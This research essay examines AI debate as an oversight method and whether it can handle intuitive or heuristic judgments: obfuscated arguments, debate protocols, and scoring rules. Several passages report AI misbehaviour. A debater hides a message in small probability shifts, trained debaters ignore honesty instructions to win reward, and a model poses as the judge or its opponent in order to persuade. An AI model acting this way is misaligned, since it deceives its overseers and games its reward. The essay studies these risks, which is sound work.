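# Questions whose true answers are known only through intuition or learned heuristics, and whether AI debate can handle them

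## What it means to know an answer without an argument for it

Some people and systems reliably answer certain kinds of questions but can't give a reason that anyone else could check. A chess network, for example, takes in a position and outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A figure such as a 90% chance of a win for White is nearly always a good guide to who is ahead, but the network has no plan or line of play to support it. In one of the networks that *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) describes, the output is just the result of about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations.

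AI debate is a proposed method for overseeing AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a human, picks the winner. The method rewards arguments, so it has no obvious way to use a judgment like the chess network's. Researchers' proposals range from excluding such judgments from debate to scoring predictions instead of arguments.

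Chess programs traditionally get their strength from searching millions of continuations before choosing a move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play without search. They used the engine Stockfish to estimate the winning percentage of every legal move in positions from 10 million games, trained the network to predict those percentages, and had it play the move with the highest prediction. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain this result, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

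The same network, however, was rated only 2299 against other programs, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) prefers "master" to "grandmaster" for networks of this type, saying that the evidence does not support the higher title. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a position where White can give checkmate in one move, but the network Leela Chess Zero ranks a pawn capture higher, at 35.8% against 28.8%.

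An unexplained judgment is sometimes more accurate than an explicit calculation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored one position at +7, where +3 already corresponds to a better than 99% chance of winning. A network put the chance of a draw at 76.3%, and the game ended in a draw.

### Two ways of knowing

In *Debate update*, the AI safety researchers Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things: step-by-step reasoning about what follows from what, as in logic or computation, and learning from data and generalising, as in pattern matching. They write that debate focuses on verifying things by step-by-step reasoning.

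They offer this division as a working hypothesis, not a theory of knowledge, and the line between the two sides blurs. Stockfish calculated its percentages by search, and Ruoss and colleagues' network then learned them as a pattern, which is closer to intuition. So the division is about how someone knows an answer, and the same answer can fall on either side. The network acquired what is usually called a learned heuristic, a rule or pattern picked up from many examples that gives good answers quickly, whether or not its owner can state it. A debater makes an unargued claim when they ask the judge to accept something based on such a heuristic, without an argument the judge could check.

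How much this matters depends on why AI systems have an advantage over people. Most theoretical work on debate assumes that the advantage comes from computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is probably wrong. No physical computer, however clever its program, is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest computational problems. If an AI system seems to solve such a problem anyway, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. This argument is theoretical, but if it holds, learned heuristics are a large part of what a judge would want from an AI system.

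Lechner and colleagues' example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. One could in principle derive the shape from physics, but Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that simulating the molecular forces is intractable even for proteins of moderate size. AlphaFold gets close to experimental accuracy without such a simulation. Feldman and Skolnick (2026) found in *AlphaInterp* that its successor, AlphaFold 3, relies heavily on comparisons with the protein's evolutionary relatives. When they withheld the relatives, the average match with the true structure fell from 0.94 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call the computations that turn sequence into structure "poorly understood".

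Forecasting relies on intuition, though it looks more like ordinary reasoning because a good forecaster can usually list considerations. The list doesn't explain why the chance that a government falls by spring is 15% and not 30%. The forecaster weighs the considerations using a feel for how hundreds of earlier questions turned out.

Much professional judgment is like this too. An experienced nurse sees that a patient is about to get worse before the readings show it, and can't say what gave it away. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which we can pick out from a thousand others without being able to say how. Polanyi added that people can still communicate some of this knowledge. A witness who can't describe a face can assemble it from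 a police collection of noses and mouths, but still can't explain how they match the nose they remember to one in the collection.

### How debate works

The basic debate protocol comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. In training, the debaters play this game repeatedly and learn whatever strategies win.

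Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth. There is reason to hope so, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs only one weak spot. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge didn't need to think of the passport or the service, because the debaters raised them.

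For big questions the debate has to be recursive. A debater splits a claim into subclaims, and the two sides pursue one of them in the same way until they reach something the judge can decide. Counting primes is another of Irving and colleagues' examples. Suppose Alice misstates the number of primes below a billion, which the judge can't count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. Since the two figures have to add up to her false total, at least one of them is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. To catch the false total, the judge has to do only some addition and that one test.

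The judge sees only one path through an enormous tree of possible disputes. That path is good evidence about the rest only because Bob would have steered the debate toward the lie wherever it was, which requires him to know which half is false.

Irving and colleagues wrote that people routinely reason with complex concepts they cannot formalise, and that it is challenging to hold debates about questions involving such concepts. Later experiments fit this worry, though they don't test it directly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but that this success had not carried over to set-ups where the gap in information was small or absent.

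### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested the protocol on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which is a long, flawed argument for a false answer. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the flaw.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, and supplies a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none.

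The rules of the game are the same as before, but the honest debater now knows only that at least one of the two premises is false, not which. Anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number by the same halving that caught Alice in the prime count. Picking at random doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can cut the range into a million stretches. The two prime factors of RSA-2048 lie in at most two of them, so a random check has at most a two-in-a-million chance of exposing the lie.

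The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it must contain a mistake somewhere but no one knows where. The two arguments look alike to a judge who can make only a limited number of checks, because every step of the honest argument that the judge checks is correct, and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof would be far easier than factoring the number, so failing to find one is some evidence that none exists. But as far as they could tell, for every physics problem they studied, one could build an obfuscated argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two ran to around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge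 would often have needed 99% confidence in a single claim to side with the honest debater.

Relying on intuition makes the honest debater's arguments long. A physicist may reach an answer through shortcuts learned from experience, but in a debate has to either justify the shortcuts or write out the whole argument without them. A debater who suspects the opponent of trickery has the same problem. In a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, a commenter imagines a debater who has done many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. That feeling may well be right, but the judge can't use it to decide the debate.

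Theorists have since solved part of this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob either disputes one of them or shows that the whole claim is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. Suppose the judge will believe a claim if most of the papers in a field support it, and Alice reports that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob can then pick a paper at random from her two thirds and have at least a one in four chance of finding an error, without knowing beforehand which ones are wrong. If she reports 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the result, so Bob can object that the claim is too sensitive. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if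 it treats human judgment as a black box. Debate can therefore handle an argument with plenty of independent support, but it still can't handle an intuition that somebody has unpacked into thirty steps, all of which must hold.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

An expert or a network may be unable to support an answer because no argument for it exists, because the argument is too long to write out, or because a good argument exists but they can't find it.

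Suppose a network learns that a faint texture in a scan goes with a disease, and no known physiology connects the two. When the network uses that texture to diagnose a new patient, there is no argument for the diagnosis, in the sense that no chain of steps leads to it from things the judge accepts. The only evidence for it is the earlier scans. One could also call that evidence an argument ("the texture went with the disease in 940 cases out of 1,000"), but it describes the network's record, not what is in this patient's scan.

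Chess is a finite game, so whenever White is winning, there is a complete proof that covers every possible defence. That proof is far too long to write down, let alone read. Deriving a protein's shape from physics is out of reach for much the same reason. Barnes and Christiano suspect that experts are entitled to 90% confidence in many more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with an argument that a layperson could check throughout.

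With RSA-2048, the ideal argument is just two numbers, which the judge would only have to multiply. The honest debater knows that they exist but can't find them. Similarly, a chess network may correctly evaluate a position as winning but be unable to produce the line of play that would convince a beginner, because the win depends on one surprising sacrifice. In both cases, more computing time or a stronger debater might turn up the argument, whereas no amount of searching will help with the scan.

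A judge can't easily tell which of the three situations a debate is in, because a debater with a sound intuition but no argument behaves the same way in all of them. A debater who is bluffing also behaves this way.

### Scoring a judgment that comes without reasons

If the judge can't inspect the reasons, the obvious alternative is to inspect the results. That takes some vocabulary, which weather forecasts supply.

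Take ten days, with rain on five of them. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another gives 80% on five of the days, and it rains on four of those; on the other five she gives 20%, and it rains on one. Both forecasters have perfect calibration, meaning that their stated probabilities agree with the frequencies: of the days given 80%, 80% were wet. Only the second has any discrimination, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. The first forecaster could have done as well without looking out of the window. (Ten days prove very little, of course. A forecaster whose "80%" days really had a 60% chance of rain would still see exactly four wet days out of five about a quarter of the time.)

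AlphaFold is meant to have both properties. It gives each part of a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* describes the score as well calibrated. The score should also discriminate between the firmly folded parts of a protein, where it should be high, and the loose links between them, where it should be low.

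A scoring rule turns forecasts into a single number. The best-known one, the Brier score, takes the stated probability, subtracts it from 1 if it rained or from 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. Low scores are good. The 50% forecaster averages 0.25 and her rival 0.16, so discrimination pays. The rule also makes honesty pay. If a forecaster's real probability is *p* and she states *q*, the penalty she should expect is

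*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. With a real probability of 80%, stating 80% costs 0.16 on average, and stating either 60% or 100% costs 0.20. A rule with this property, that stating one's real probability gives the best expected score, is a proper scoring rule.

Simply declaring a winner in a debate can reward exaggerated probabilities. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim whose honest probability is 98%, where the dishonest debater states 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the exaggerator wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore switched to a proper scoring rule, which uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two debaters' probabilities for the actual outcome. Under that rule, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 each time the claim turns out true and loses about 5.3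 each time it turns out false, so over a hundred such claims the gains total about 2 and the losses nearly 11.

However, all of these scores require a known outcome. Forecasters can check a rain forecast by the evening, and a laboratory can eventually test a prediction about a protein. But for the questions where a judge most needs help from a stronger system, the outcome may come years too late or not at all.

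## How debate theory represents knowledge that only the debaters have

When no outcome will arrive in time to check a judgment, the judge has to rely on arguments. Theorists have tried to work out which questions a judge can settle this way, using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. Their models have to represent a person's judgment and a machine's intuition, which no one can write down as formulas. They represent each as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step without showing how.

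### Human judgment as a black box

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's original analysis put no limit on the debaters' computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) asked what happens when the honest debater has only a realistic amount. Suppose a person could settle a question by following a long set of instructions with *T* steps. Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, throw out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment, so each such decision counts as one query to the human oracle.

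In the simplest version, Alice writes out all *T* steps, and wherever the instructions call for a judgment, she predicts what a person would say. Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and asks a person at most one question about it. Alice wins if the step is right; otherwise, Bob wins.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because neither the debaters nor the judge has to do much work. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is not much more than following the instructions takes. That is enough to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer is the same for a thousand steps as for a billion. The debaters' own predictions don't count towards this number, because they come from what the AI systems have already learned about people.

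People disagree, so in a more realistic version Alice states probabilities, for example that 75% of raters would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. The number of votes no longer depends on *T*, but it does depend on how far errors in the individual probabilities can shift the conclusion. Even if a one-point error in the probabilities shifts the conclusion by no more than one point, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million votes to settle one objection. Proofs of this kind seldom aim for small constants, and the computer-checked version of this proof uses different ones.

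The judge doesn't need to read much either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made of simple logical operations. If Alice writes out the results of a billion of them, the judge needs to read only 30 bits to see which operation Bob objects to and three more to check it. They prove that a similarly small number of bits is enough for everything debate can efficiently decide, although this result again assumes all-powerful debaters. The bottleneck in doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out all *T* steps.

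### A second oracle for the debaters' heuristics

A debater that relies on a learned heuristic doesn't go through *T* human-sized steps. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen and Irving describe an extreme case in which the human-judgeable version of an answer is about as long as all the data a language model was trained on, but the model has learned a heuristic that needs only *T*^(1/100) steps. Taken literally, with ten trillion words of data, that is between one and two steps. The honest debater would have to write something as long as its entire training data to defend an answer it can produce almost at once.

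Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore add a second oracle, *D*, to the human oracle, *H*. *D* represents the debaters' heuristics. Both oracles can reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know". *D* can answer every query that *H* can, as well as some on which *H* returns "I don't know", and these extra answers represent the knowledge that only the debaters have.

The judge can consult *H* but not *D*, so the model needs a link between them. Brown-Cohen and Irving assume that a longer procedure, using only steps that a person can judge, would reproduce any single answer from *D*. A function *c* gives the length of this procedure, so replacing a heuristic query of length *n* takes about *c*(*n*) human-judgeable steps. They accept that if *D* were too far beyond *H*, a judge with access only to *H* could do nothing interesting.

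Suppose Alice's reasoning calls on her heuristic 1,000 times, and each call stands for 1,000,000 steps that a human can judge. In doubly-efficient debate, she would have to write out a flat transcript of a billion steps. In a recursive debate with two levels, she writes down only the 1,000 calls and their answers. Bob picks one answer he says is false, and Alice writes out the million steps behind only that answer. Bob then points to one of those steps, and the judge checks it. Alice has written 1,001,000 steps, about a thousandth of the flat transcript.

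Debate saves more steps when there are more levels of heuristics. If each step of a heuristic breaks down into 1,000 steps of a simpler one, and this repeats for four levels, the full argument has a trillion steps, but a debate needs only about 4,000.

This depends on Bob being able to tell which answer is false. If *D* has the answers, he can send it the same 1,000 queries and compare. But suppose *D* returns "I don't know" to every query. Alice still answers each one "yes" or "no", and exactly one of her answers is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 works this way.

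If Bob picks at random, he has a one in a thousand chance of finding the false answer. To be certain of finding it, he would need Alice to write out the steps behind all 1,000 answers, which brings the total back to a billion steps. A single false answer that neither debater can locate therefore eliminates the saving.

Nearly everything Alice wrote is true, but she lied when she claimed to have the answers. The judge can't detect this lie without being able to consult *D*. Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob expose her by planting questions whose answers he secretly knows, but they also found problems for which nobody can efficiently make such questions.

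### What a human-checkable version would prove

Brown-Cohen and Irving use the extended Church-Turing thesis to answer the objection that some of what an AI system does may not break down into steps a human can judge. The thesis holds that a Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, so *n* steps become at most about *n*^*k* for some fixed *k*. A person's judgment and an AI system's heuristic are both computations, so if the thesis is right, every such heuristic has a human-checkable version that is only polynomially longer.

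They add that this may not help much. If a heuristic takes 1,000 steps and *k* is 3, the human version takes a billion. They also mention *k* = 100, for which the human version would take 10^300 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The thesis also leaves a second problem unsolved, because the human-checkable version it guarantees is a record of the machine's computation, which need not contain a reason to believe the result. A patient judge could follow all 7.6 billion arithmetic operations in a chess network and agree with each one. The judge would then know that the network outputs a 90% chance of a win, but not why positions with that output are usually won. The operations would check out just as well if the network had learned to rely on patterns that don't predict wins.

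The two-oracle model leaves out this difference because it treats every yes-or-no answer from *D* as correct. It can describe how a debater might defend a reliable heuristic, but not how anyone would find out that it is reliable.

### Why there have to be two debaters

A result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone involved gets access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle does. Debate needs results like this because the judge is a person, and we can ask people questions but can't break their judgment down and manipulate it as a formula.

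This requirement rules out some powerful methods. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. The proof turns logic into algebra. "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). With 0 for false and 1 for true, these expressions give the same results as the logic, but they also have values when *x* is 5 or 17. The verifier asks the prover about the values at random numbers like these and is almost certain to catch a lie.

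The method breaks down when the formula includes human judgment. A person can say whether a study is flawed, but can't give a verdict for the case where "flawed" equals 17. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a black box. Two competing debaters can make up for this failure, because their game uses only the yes-or-no answers that people can give. With a human judge, therefore, no way of questioning a single AI system, however clever, could fully replace the opponent in a debate.

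### The limit on bounded debaters

Those results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class of problems called MA. The letters stand for Merlin, who can find proofs but isn't trustworthy, and Arthur, who has limited time and can toss coins. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Merlin can give Arthur a written proof of polynomial length and Arthur can check it in polynomial time, with these odds:

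- If the true answer is yes, some proof leads Arthur to accept with a probability above 2/3.
- If the true answer is no, every possible proof has less than a 1/3 chance of convincing him.

In debate theory, Arthur may also consult the human oracle.

The limit arises because an honest opponent with limited time can be relied on to find a flaw only in an argument it could search in full, and a debater could simply write out an argument of that length. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters might use their own clever concepts to find the weak spot in an exponentially long human argument without going through all of it, but they now call that hope "overly optimistic". They present the limit as an analogy from complexity theory, and they also report that it caused serious problems in their experiments with people.

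Doubly-efficient debate reaches this limit, at least for arguments in which small errors don't add up to a large one. Judging such arguments takes very little work, but they must still be short enough for the honest debater to write.

### Letting both debaters use the same heuristics

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposed a protocol to deal with the false answer that nobody can find. Its main theorem originally contained an error, which three later co-authors found and fixed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version.

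Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only has to state a probability for each subclaim instead of finding the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until the last round, which a human judges. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error.

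Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. If Alice picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Betting that 90% is too high does no better. Bob has to say how the subclaims are connected because ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, would all be true 35% of the time, which would make Alice's false conclusion look fairly plausible.

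The theory represents learned heuristics as a set of functions that both debaters can call. Alice's strategy is one of these functions, and Bob's strategy is a larger computation that can call functions from the set at every step. In the theorem, Alice counts as knowing her argument if a single function in the set correctly answers every subclaim that comes up, down to the ones that people judge.

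A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two debaters are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee wouldn't hold if Alice were a very different or stronger model. He wrote that any result of this kind needs some assurance that "B knows what A knows". The theory therefore covers knowledge that both debaters have and the judge lacks, but not knowledge that only one debater has.

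The protocol also requires Alice's argument to be stable. Suppose each of her subclaims gets the wrong answer with probability at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the probability of a wrong conclusion is then at most *ρ* times *ε*, however the errors are correlated. For an argument with thirty steps that must all be correct, *ρ* is 30, because if each step is wrong 1% of the time and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion is wrong 30% of the time.

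Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with *d* levels. If Alice knows her argument and it is *ρ*-stable, she can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. And whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so she can't gain by lying. The second result holds even if her argument is unstable, although she may then lose when she is right.

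However, the size of Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. With *ρ* = 4 and ten levels, training would also need on the order of a million debates before it produced a useful signal.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him through a series of corrections, each requiring true answers that would take exponential computing power to find. Experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training would produce such a Bob.

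### The honest arguments that still lose

Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In the post's comments, Barnes pointed out that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes didn't think the new protocol could handle the original examples.

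Irving agreed with Barnes, and the 2026 paper says that the protocol rejects some true claims because it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. The post also leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, suggested that the result should still matter to anyone who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Both points seem right, because the theorem mainly makes progress on rejecting false answers.

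Barnes would like a protocol that could recognise when an argument follows the debaters' own understanding, meaning the debaters would know where to look if it had a flaw. The proof that a primality test works is such an argument, because mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is right. Barnes adds that even this protocol might miss some of what models know, because they may have no human-understandable argument for it.

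Pfau proposed a test that comes close to that situation. The debaters see a proof from a textbook, the judge doesn't, and the question is whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't show which proof the book uses. The honest debater has to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural, and Pfau says it is unclear what would count as independent evidence of that naturalness.

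### What else a correct debate can convey

These results all concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what else a debater can tell the judge during the debate. It uses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states a probability at every step. Nobody can estimate these probabilities exactly, so the rules have to allow her small errors, and she can use that freedom for her own purposes.

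In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She shifts each of her probabilities slightly, up if the hidden claim is true and down if it is false. Holland and colleagues prove that if the shifts are small enough, her chance of winning changes by at most about 1.3 percentage points. In the most favourable case, the limit on each shift is about 0.04 percentage points per step.

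Each shift reveals almost nothing, but the information adds up in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift. Ignoring constant factors, shifts of that size would reveal a substantial part of the hidden claim after about six million steps, as long as the steps are uncertain. A flat transcript of a billion steps could easily contain that many uncertain steps.

This is a particular problem for intuitive judgments, because Alice gives no argument for her probabilities. If she says 75.04%, nobody can tell from that number alone whether it is her honest estimate or 75% with a little added.

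Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob challenge the average error over many recent steps as well as the error in a single step. With a window of 10,000 steps, he could catch a steady shift of about 0.007 percentage points, though the judge would have more to check. They claim only that this change limits the strategy they studied. Alice could get around the new challenge by shifting one probability up and the next one down, in an order that depends on the hidden claim, so that her errors average out but still carry the message.

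## The case for keeping unargued claims out of debate

The simplest way to deal with a claim that a debater can't support is for the judge to ignore it. A debater may still use intuition to find an answer or to choose which argument to pursue, but the judge gives no weight to "I can see that it is so." People can hold this view and still think intuition is often reliable. They worry about what happens to reports of intuition once two debaters are competing.

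### Why "I can see it" tells the judge nothing

Suppose a judge thinks an answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and Alice has an intuition about such questions that is right 90% of the time. If she reported it, she would say "yes" nine times as often when the answer is yes as when it is no. Hearing "yes" would therefore give the judge a likelihood ratio of nine, which raises the judge's probability of yes from 50% to 90%.

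In a debate, though, Alice wants to win by arguing for yes. When her intuition points to no, she can still say that she sees a yes, because nobody can check. If she bluffs in half of those cases, she will claim to see a yes 95% of the time when the answer is yes and 55% of the time when it is no. Her claim should then raise the judge's probability of yes from 50% to only 63%. If she always bluffs, she makes the claim whatever the answer is, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 50%. Bob can just as easily claim to see a no.

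Alice loses nothing by bluffing, so she gains from it whenever the judge gives her claim any weight. Training reinforces whatever wins, so it should push both debaters towards always making the claim. Their intuition is still right 90% of the time, but the judge can no longer learn anything from what they say about it.

Telling the debaters to be honest may not help. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to play both sides of a debate about mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one AI system's verdicts serve as another's reward.) One side, Alice, proposed a solution, the other, Bob, criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. One version of Bob's instructions told him to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher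 when the judge rejected them. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved just like a Bob instructed to make the strongest case against Alice.

Debaters may also sound equally sure without bluffing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten language models and privately asked each model after every speech to rate its chance of winning. The average rating rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%. The models were rating their chances of winning, not of being right, and Prasad and Nguyen hadn't trained them to debate. But the models had no opponent to impress when they gave these ratings, and the two sides' chances still added up to far more than 100%.

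### What a liar risks

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Barnes described one debater as having a tree of claims in their head, while the other moves through it looking for a leaf with a flaw. The leaves are the claims at the ends of the branches, simple enough for a person to check. In the prime-counting example, Alice's false total forced her to make one false statement after another, each adding a risk of being caught that an honest debater would not have faced.

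Alice can falsely report an intuition without committing herself to any further claims. Bob can reply that he doesn't share the intuition, but he would say so whether or not it was true. Learning the true answer later wouldn't show that Alice had lied, because honest intuitions are sometimes wrong too. Penalizing such lies would require some way of scoring the claims afterwards.

Cross-examining a debater who relies on intuition doesn't help much either. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced a form of cross-examination in *Writeup*, their account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019. A debater may question a saved copy of the opponent, which has no record of what was said later in the debate, and quote its answers to the judge. A dishonest debater who keeps changing what a term means then has to settle every detail in advance or risk self-contradiction. But a debater who says only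 "it looks right to me" has given hardly any details to contradict.

### How small doubts add up

Even if a judge accepts unargued claims only for small steps about which the debater is very sure, the argument as a whole can still be unlikely to hold. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 subclaims, all of which must be true, and she intuitively gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

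The argument's chance of being sound could also be much lower or much higher. If exactly one subclaim is false and nobody knows which, each can have a 99% chance of being true even though the argument is certainly flawed. If the subclaims are either all true or all false, the argument has a 99% chance of being sound. A judge who examines one subclaim can't tell these cases apart.

The judge could demand more confidence, but Alice would need to be about 99.9% sure of each subclaim to be 90% sure of the whole argument, again assuming independent errors. It seems hard for anyone in a debate to distinguish feeling 99% sure from feeling 99.9% sure. Even when outcomes are known, someone would have to check about 300 claims, each 99% likely to be true, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

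### What happened when people debated physics

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. It stays the same. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges without expertise to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

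The first debates were free-form and didn't work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced stricter rules. Each side made two to four short claims and objected to the other's. The debate then continued on one disputed objection, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

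Barnes and colleagues also left out questions whose answers nobody could explain. One was about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs that walk down stairs. Videos showed definitively what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation. They wrote that they didn't expect or require debate to work when a debater has evidence that something is true but doesn't know why. They were choosing test questions, not setting a rule for supervising real systems, and the choice was stricter than necessary, since a judge could have watched the videos.

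The stricter rules stopped much of the evasion, but Barnes and Christiano then ran into obfuscated arguments. They describe how a dishonest debater can build one to defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. Splitting each claim in a similar way gives four, still with exactly one false, and after five rounds there are 32. The honest debater can then say only that each claim is about 97% likely to be true, while the dishonest debater gives each one 100%.

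A dishonest debater can raise the same doubt about an honest argument. In the two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the largest disagreement over any leaf had the honest side at about 100% and the dishonest side at 96%.

A judge can do very little with that difference. If "about 100%" means 99.9%, then under the logarithmic scoring rule the honest debater gains about 0.04 when the judge decides the claim is true and loses about 3.7 when the judge decides it is false. The honest debater gains on average only if the judge accepts the true claim at least 98.9% of the time. That is close to the 99% confidence that Barnes and Christiano's judges often needed, which the two researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The judge also can't look for the errors that a 4% error rate would produce, because it would take about 74 leaves to have a 95% chance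 of finding one, and a debate ends at a single leaf.

This evidence comes from a small set of physics problems, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But it does show that the accumulation problem arose in ordinary language, even when people were trying hard to prevent it by design.

### What trained debaters do to a judge

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models that learned from the judge's verdicts. They first trained Alice without an opponent. Her reward kept rising, but after some initial improvement her answers became less accurate. She had learned to persuade the judge with bare assertions, inserting comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments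 shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

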